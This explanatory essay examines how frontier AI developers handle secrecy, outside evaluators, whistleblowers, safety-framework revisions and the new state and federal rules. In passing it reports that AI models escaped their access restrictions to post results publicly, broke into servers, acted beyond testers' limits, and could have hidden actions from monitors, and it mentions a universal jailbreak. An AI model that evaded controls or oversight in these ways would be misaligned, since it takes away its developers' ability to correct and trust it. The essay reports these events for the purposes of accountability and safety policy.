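Ten readers will probably miss the flaw. The first fifty provide most of the benefit, and each reader beyond a hundred adds almost nothing except the risk of a leak. On these numbers, a company has good reason not to tell everyone, but that doesn't justify telling only ten people. Adding six outside evaluators to a group of fifty would raise the chance of a leak by about one percentage point. The formula probably understates the evaluators' contribution, since colleagues who built a model together tend to overlook the same things.

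Secrecy also makes it harder to object. An employee who doubts a design can't ask a friend at another company whether the worry is reasonable. If only a dozen people know about the design, managers can easily guess who complained. An employee who resigns over the design can't tell anyone exactly why, so the public can't judge whether the complaint was sensible.

Outside evaluators often see a model only after the company has made the main decisions about it. The British government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works across many kinds of request, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI has sometimes given testers earlier access. It told a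 Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the versions it was considering for launch, though by then it had already decided to train the model.

### Good reasons to keep secrets

Someone who steals a finished frontier model, or the method behind it, avoids almost all the cost of building it and may be careless with it. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, developers worry that evaluators who work in their offices could take what they learn to competitors. Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

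Some findings would be dangerous to publish. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI that summer, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. Publishing the details before OpenAI fixed the flaw would have been reckless. Other material is private, such as customers' conversations in usage records and remarks in internal messages by employees who never agreed to let outsiders read them.

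Outside testing can itself cause accidents. Evaluators sometimes ask for a model with weaker safeguards so they can measure its capabilities. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had acted beyond the limits two outside partners had set in their tests.

These are strong reasons to keep details from the public, but weaker reasons to keep them from a vetted evaluator who uses the company's laptop in its office. They hardly ever justify hiding the fact that a problem exists. When competitors are close, rapid progress makes a new training method more valuable at the time it leaks. But it also makes the method go out of date sooner, so a developer could promise to publish most of its redacted material after a year without much harm to its business.

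### Models that only the developer knows about

In January 2025, METR argued that testing before release wasn't enough, because a model can be dangerous before the public has it. A model that staff use for three months before release may already have written code, run experiments and helped train its successor.

In one fairly harmless example, OpenAI told a model during an internal test to post its results only to an internal message channel. The model followed conflicting instructions that came with the task, spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its internet access, and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Anyone could have seen the post, but a stranger would have had little reason to suspect that an AI model had escaped its restrictions to put it there. People outside the company learned what had happened because OpenAI chose to disclose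 it.

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, came into force in January 2026 and has weaker disclosure rules for internal use than for release. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model it releases. For internal use, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests. A company that finishes a model every month or two could build two or three between summaries.

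Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. They have 24 hours to tell an authority, such as the police, if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone. Deception counts if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When agents break into another company's servers and nobody is hurt, the developer may have no duty under this part of the law to report it.

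In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outsiders can't check that number without the company's records.

In some respects, companies' own policies go further than the law requires. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered models it had not released, and OpenAI now reviews models before staff can use them. For a pilot study in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave an outside evaluator, METR, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, unless the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.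 This statement is useful because METR had seen the redacted material. But participation was voluntary, and any of the four companies could decline next time.

Developers are also trying to influence what the law will require. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that would build on state laws, including SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. OpenAI later backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have stopped states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected to the bill and to the private lobbying, which made it hard for Anthropic's own staff to argue against the bill. After the draft leaked,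 Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign, although he said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the terms, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman later said the company had removed the clauses in May.

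A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out. Someone deciding whether to speak has to weigh a small chance of losing most of their savings against an uncertain benefit to the public. The agreement also bound people after they left, when they would otherwise have been freest to talk.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) covered it that day. The signatories asked developers to stop banning criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish those who went public after other routes had failed. Their main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who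 report illegal activity, whereas much of what worried them about AI was legal.

SB 53 partly closes that gap. A frontier developer in California may not punish a safety employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. A warning sent through this channel should reach the board even if the chief executive opposes it, but because the board is told quarterly, the warning may arrive after the launch.

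The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem by chance must rely on older laws. A "catastrophic" risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The list of people to whom an employee may report doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators. The law doesn't clearly protect a safety researcher who talks to an evaluator, though that may be the most natural way to check a concern.

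### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety, in a dispute that began with a question about how AI models reason. Reasoning models write out their working, which lets staff look for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI's researchers used such records to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In 2025, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, with co-authors from several developers, that urged companies to preserve the ability to monitor models this way.

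The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, people at several developers were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a proposal that companies avoid these designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He says he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

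Korbak was on the team that worked with METR on its investigation of the break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak communicated with him on both OpenAI's internal system and Signal, a private messaging app.

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but he also said publicly that he worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI was investigating the leak. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their Signal chats. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

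OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement on 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that they had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined" in a letter the three had published. The leaders also denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

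The researchers deny leaking anything. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang said OpenAI instead cited her access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting work, and says she had asked the company to remove it and had reported the one sensitive message she opened by accident. OpenAI later told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem. Greenblatt also denies being the source of the leak.

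OpenAI still hasn't said publicly what information it accuses the three fired researchers of mishandling, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they were supposed to have mishandled. OpenAI didn't answer directly when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*.

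CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that Balesni publicly said OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three had openly criticised the industry while working at OpenAI, which is some evidence against this. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The dismissals followed a leak inquiry, not one of these posts, so the leak seems the likelier trigger. But nothing public shows that any of the three was responsible for it. Wiblin thought the stated reasons were weak and probably a pretext, partly because they differed from person to person. Another possibility is that OpenAI could not prove who had leaked and no longer trusted people whose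 messages it couldn't read.

An employer that explains a leak in detail may have to repeat the secret. OpenAI could avoid this by letting an independent lawyer read the evidence and publish a reasoned conclusion. Its directors have an interest in arranging such a review, because staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell what they are allowed to do. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to speak to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody has measured the effect. He proposes clear written rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would take little effort and would help whichever side is right.

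Secrecy complicates the proposed industry agreement to avoid less readable designs. Companies can't agree to avoid a design that none of them will discuss, but if Pachocki is right, publicising one could encourage competitors to copy it. Someone would also have to check that companies were keeping the agreement.

### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. This arrangement is meant to let a few people see confidential information and tell everyone else whether the company's conclusions are sound.

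Anthropic tried a smaller version in 2025. It gave METR both the redacted and the full text of a risk report, and METR commented publicly on the redactions and the argument. Such access hasn't made METR agree with everything, since it had also seen unpublished material before it criticised Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR published both its original and updated reviews of that report and described what had changed.

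On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had equipment, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model designs. If METR disagrees with a redaction, it can say so and describe in general terms what is missing. Anthropic has also encouraged staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

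METR is the only evaluator with this much access so far. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access, and it can still stop evaluators in the lowest one from publishing.

These terms still leave Anthropic with a lot of control. Its heavy redactions to METR's autumn study of research speed show how much a short list of exceptions can remove. Anthropic also told staff not to share model architectures with METR because the risk of leaks was too high. If a new architecture made a model's reasoning harder to read, METR could notice this by studying the model's output but might not learn the cause.

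Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators place inspectors inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of inspectors and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". METR could expand, since it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. A bigger difference is that METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't ask its inspectors to leave.

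### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. METR will study harmful or unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. Transluce will evaluate OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training.

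thezvi quotes the terms at length, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives further details of Apollo's. The table also includes METR's work at Anthropic and the summer exercise at OpenAI.

| Evaluator | What it can see | Main limits | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Internal systems and tools, much as Anthropic's risk staff do | No model architectures | Its own assessments without approval; it can describe and dispute redactions |
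| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 (one person each, three weeks) | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Escorts on site; company devices that stayed there | A broad summary; it could not independently disclose redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, results and monitoring records | Agreed questions, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
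| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, records of the model's actions and monitoring data from one training run | In the first phase, only that run | Findings within the agreed arrangements |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Selected models, alignment tests, results and safety documents | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Few details announced | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

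Apollo's terms are a clear improvement on those of the summer exercise. OpenAI received a 61-page report then, but the public got only a summary, and readers couldn't learn from the evaluators what OpenAI had removed. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess.

Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. Suppose an engineer says that the team skipped a check before staff began using a model, and Apollo finds no document that proves it. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing but wouldn't learn about the skipped check. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also makes written records much more important,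 and these don't usually mention skipped checks.

The four assessors aren't equally independent. Goodfire's work resembles a contractor's, since its first duty is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of its independence, but a company that might sell itself to OpenAI is awkwardly placed to criticise OpenAI.

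### Altman's September pledge

On 12 September, after Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The November agreements don't meet that standard. The assessors' projects are short, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and they can't read its internal Slack messages. According to thezvi, no assessor is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

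Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's study would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR asked for access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including to training code.

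Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, given Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. All three dismissed researchers regard the November terms as a retreat.

OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge. The company wrote that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. It said it had to balance deep access with security and confidentiality. It presented the agreements with assessors as a first phase, with longer embedded projects to follow, and as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which six companies voluntarily signed in September. OpenAI may well be keeping its commitments under the Accord, which are weaker than Altman's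 pledge. Altman could still keep his pledge in a later phase.

More time would help outside evaluators as much as more access, because permission to read everything is of little use to a small team without the time to read it. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, its team of three initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually got six. There was so much material that the team handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

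Most of these projects examine models and safeguards, so outsiders would not learn from them what executives did with the results. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It is due to include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, which would let an outsider compare the results with the decisions of OpenAI's leaders.

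## Safety rules written in advance, and their revision

Outsiders can judge a launch decision more easily if the company said beforehand which test results would make it stop. A safety framework should also help the company's leaders. If they agree early on how much danger they will accept, they don't have to argue about it in launch week, when customers may be waiting and a competitor may have just released something better. Early rules also give staff time to build good protection against theft or misuse, which takes months.

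A company can rewrite its own safety rules, which weakens them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule requires a developer to hold back a model for two months after a certain test result, at a cost of $2 billion. The company could break the rule openly and lose $3 billion as customers and staff stop trusting it. It could amend the rule first, which might cost $500 million because fewer people would notice. Or it could decide that the model hasn't really reached the threshold, which costs almost nothing if the evidence is unclear. The rule delays the launch only if obeying it is the cheapest option. Rapid progress can therefore weaken a rule even if its wording stays the same, because growing revenue makes delay more expensive and unclear tests make it easier to argue that a model hasn't reached the threshold.

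### The parts of a safety framework

A typical framework has six working parts, and each leaves something for people to decide on the day.

| Part | What it does | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Defines a dangerous ability | Whether the definition fits this model |
| Test | Produces evidence about the ability | Whether a low score means a harmless model or a poor test |
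| Required safeguard | Sets the protection that the ability calls for | Whether the protection is strong enough |
| Decision-maker | Makes someone responsible for approval | How much remaining risk to accept |
| Exception | Allows a departure from the rule in stated conditions | Whether those conditions exist |
| Amendment | Lets the company change the rule | Whether to change it before or after the next model |

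Companies often keep the most discretion over the most important actions, such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they studied use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for these actions. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Flexible wording may be sensible while the science is uncertain, but it prevents outsiders from predicting what the company will do.

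Judgement matters most when tests can't rule a danger out. Staff can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to demonstrate that ability, but a failed attempt may only mean that they used the wrong method. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could automate entry-level AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for any model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5.

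When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on whether staff must show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required staff to show that a model was well short of each threshold. In May 2025 they could no longer show this for help with chemical and biological weapons, so the company switched on stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by the employee who led the policy's latest rewrite. If the policy had required proof of danger first, the company might never have switched on the safeguards.

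Anthropic could be cautious about ASL-3 because it could build the safeguards and still sell the model. When nobody knows how to build a safeguard in time, the same rule requires the company to stop, perhaps for years, over a danger it can't demonstrate.

### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels and tied stronger models to higher levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind.

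Anthropic made the first big revision in October 2024. It had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. It also downgraded one threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, to a checkpoint that led to more testing rather than stronger safeguards. The revised policy kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

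On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. The company first applied the standard to a model eight days later. The person who led the later rewrite wrote that stopping such employees would have been "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having", which is unusually direct evidence that a deadline shaped a safety rule.

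Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. The policy and its change log describe the main changes.

| Question | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What if adequate safeguards aren't ready? | Anthropic doesn't train or deploy the model | Anthropic publishes its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks |
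| What must future safeguards achieve? | An acceptable level of risk from Anthropic's own models | A strong argument that the models are safe, which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but can't promise to follow alone |
| Who approves? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, plus the board and the trust if the case rests heavily on risks from competitors |
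| Who checks from outside? | Experts whose advice Anthropic seeks | Independent reviewers, compulsory if a heavily redacted report covers models that could greatly speed up research |

Anthropic's official reason was that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

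The lead author, who had been pushing for the change for about a year, put more weight on faults in the old design. The policy had worked well when its goals were within reach. Making models hard to trick into giving dangerous help took work from many departments with other priorities, and the lead author doubts that Anthropic would have managed it without a written goal. But staff generally understood the next levels to require protection against state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. The lead author saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something with much the same effect.

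Rapid progress contributed to the change. If the dangerous abilities had been fifteen years away, Anthropic would have had time to build the security and wouldn't have had to choose between its rule and its next model. But speed wasn't the only cause, since the lead author also opposes slowing down when others won't, and thinks a pause based on uncertain evidence could look like a false alarm.

The post also says that the old policy seemed to put "distortive pressure" on risk assessments. If a finding of danger would stop the whole company, the people who interpret the tests have a strong reason to avoid that finding. A strict rule can therefore bias the assessments. A looser rule reduces this pressure only by making less depend on the result.

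Critics objected that Anthropic had replaced a promise with its own opinion. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complained that the company would now rely on arguments that seemed reasonable to itself, but still preferred an open retreat to a company quietly breaking its word later. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the change "massive" because the old text read as unconditional.

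The lead author replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. METR's original 2023 proposal for such policies also included an escape clause, but a company using it was expected to exhaust other options first, and to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. The lead author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for people's impression that the policy was a binding promise. The critics are right that outsiders can no longer say, as they could in 2025, what Anthropic has promised to do if a safeguard isn't ready, and must now wait for its explanation.

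### What replaced the commitment

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals that are "not hard commitments". It also promises to delay development or deployment in two situations that depend on competitors. The first is when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that could greatly accelerate research, and there is clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. This delay can last only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic must then match their precautions.

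Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Leaders are under the most pressure in that situation, and Anthropic gave it as its reason for dropping the old rule. Clear evidence about what every competitor is doing will also be hard to find, because companies hide their unreleased models.

The requirement for the board and the trust to approve some Risk Reports may prove more valuable. It applies when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The trustees, who can normally only advise, then have to agree explicitly. However, executives make the case for going ahead, and they can present it as resting on other grounds. The reports also don't come with every model, so a new model may be in use for months before the trustees see a full report on it.

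Later revisions tightened some rules and loosened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, and clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. It then reworded two thresholds, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons previously covered AI that could "significantly help" a team with moderate resources and expert backing cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. By July, the AI had to be capable of replacing one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but damage comparable to Covid-19 was enough. The new threshold is easier to test, but it is hard to say whether it is stricter, because it requires greater ability and less harm.

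Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was previously a model that could fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Models now meet it if they could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of overall progress doubles. METR's autumn estimate could neither confirm nor rule out such a doubling. Anthropic now bases the normal pace on at least three model generations. In its example, computing power and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. An 18-fold gain is only about 1.3 times the normal pace, since log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3.

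In October, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet this threshold. The old policy had a similar one, for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, and tied it to security that staff thought they couldn't build in time. So within about eight months of dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic was close to a decision it had written that commitment for. Under the current policy, crossing the threshold requires more reporting, a list of security projects and outside review of heavily redacted reports, but it doesn't by itself require a delay.

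### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its requirements for a particular kind of danger if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so this provision may change.

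Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is vaguer. It treats many of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

OpenAI's clause is better because outsiders would at least learn that the company had used it. But its requirement that OpenAI stay more protective than the competitor is a low standard when the competitor is careless. If the competitor blocks half of dangerous requests, OpenAI could drop from blocking 95% to 55% and still meet that requirement. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies measuring risk against each other could weaken their standards together.

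The argument behind these clauses is reasonable for misuse but weak for accidents. If criminals can already use a competitor's unprotected model to attack a hospital's computers, a second such model gives them little extra help. But suppose each company's model has an independent 5% chance of escaping and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, nearly double the risk from one company. Directors could reasonably accept the argument for safeguards against misuse and reject it for safeguards against a model acting on its own.

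### Learning or pressure

A company that never revised its rules would end up following bad ones. Version 3.0's lead author wants people to judge each change on its merits, without a strong presumption against change. That is fair, but outsiders rarely have all the evidence, so they also need signs of why a company changed its rules.

A company that has learned something can cite evidence that others can check. Its revisions will sometimes make the rules stricter, and they needn't come just before a model that would have broken the old version. The most convincing sign is that the company accepts the burden of applying the old rule to the model now under review and uses the new rule only for later models. If the flaw in the old rule is too serious for that, independent directors could approve the exception and publish their reasons. Stelling and colleagues add that without a log of changes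 and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. Anthropic keeps such a log and marks the differences between most versions, so outsiders can check its revisions for these signs.

| Revision | Signs of learning | Signs of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: six months between tests instead of three | Anthropic disclosed its lapses and explained why rushed tests are poor | It relaxed a limit that it had just missed |
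| May 2025: security standard leaves out sophisticated insiders | Staff had disagreed about what the standard required | The standard first applied to a model eight days later |
| February 2026: no commitment to pause | A year of internal argument; new reports and outside reviews | The company expected to reach thresholds whose safeguards it couldn't build in time |
| April 2026: trust can request reviews and approve reviewers | Outsiders gain power over management | None obvious |
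| July 2026: new definition of accelerated research | A clearer baseline and a worked example | Anthropic said three months later that it might soon meet the definition |

The timing of the May 2025 revision makes it look most like a response to pressure. The February 2026 revision came partly from pressure and partly from learning. Anthropic had learned that it couldn't keep its promise, and it had learned this because its models were improving faster than its security.

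### Rules that companies cannot amend

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. The developer must also explain how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law does not limit how much risk a developer may accept, and directors can still change the framework, but a board that wants to ignore its own rule for one launch must either change the rule publicly or break the law.

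The maximum fine of $1 million is a weak deterrent, because Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of revenue. A public case by the attorney general would probably worry directors more, especially at a listed company whose shareholders could sue as well.

New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. State laws like these affect a board mainly through publishing and reporting requirements, which make a bad decision harder to hide but don't usually prevent it.

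Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict or withdraw it, and to fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, which is enough to matter in a launch decision. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable under criteria they set themselves beforehand, and they send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The EU's authority over a model that an American company uses only internally is less certain.

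### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as voluntary and quotes Trump calling the approach "self-policing". Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to designate an independent board committee to receive reports from the internal team and the outside reviewer.

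The committee is the part of the accord most likely to change a board's choices. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee must also ensure that the company fixes any problems the teams and auditors find. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such committees. Meta and xAI had almost no written role for their boards, so directors there should now at least receive the reports, and if they do, they can no longer claim they weren't told about a failed safeguard.

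But the Accord does not require a launch to wait for the committee, and at both companies the founder has enough votes to choose the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies share no common auditor or testing method, though they agreed to meet regularly and set standards. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor and still comply with the Accord. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

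### Who could order a halt

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would let a court stop a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and exceed the thresholds in SB 53 (50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage). It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask for an order, and a federal judge would decide. Evaluators registered with the department would check the companies and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

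The court could also stop a company from using a model internally. Even thezvi, a harsh critic of the bill, called this a big improvement. A board could no longer assume that an unreleased model was beyond a court's reach.

Critics mainly object that the government could hardly ever use the power. According to Wiblin, it would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and the judge wouldn't defer to its expertise. An order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved the whole case again. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared 113 days after the date it covered. To keep a model switched off for that long, the government would have to prove its case three times. Wiblin also doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as imminent.

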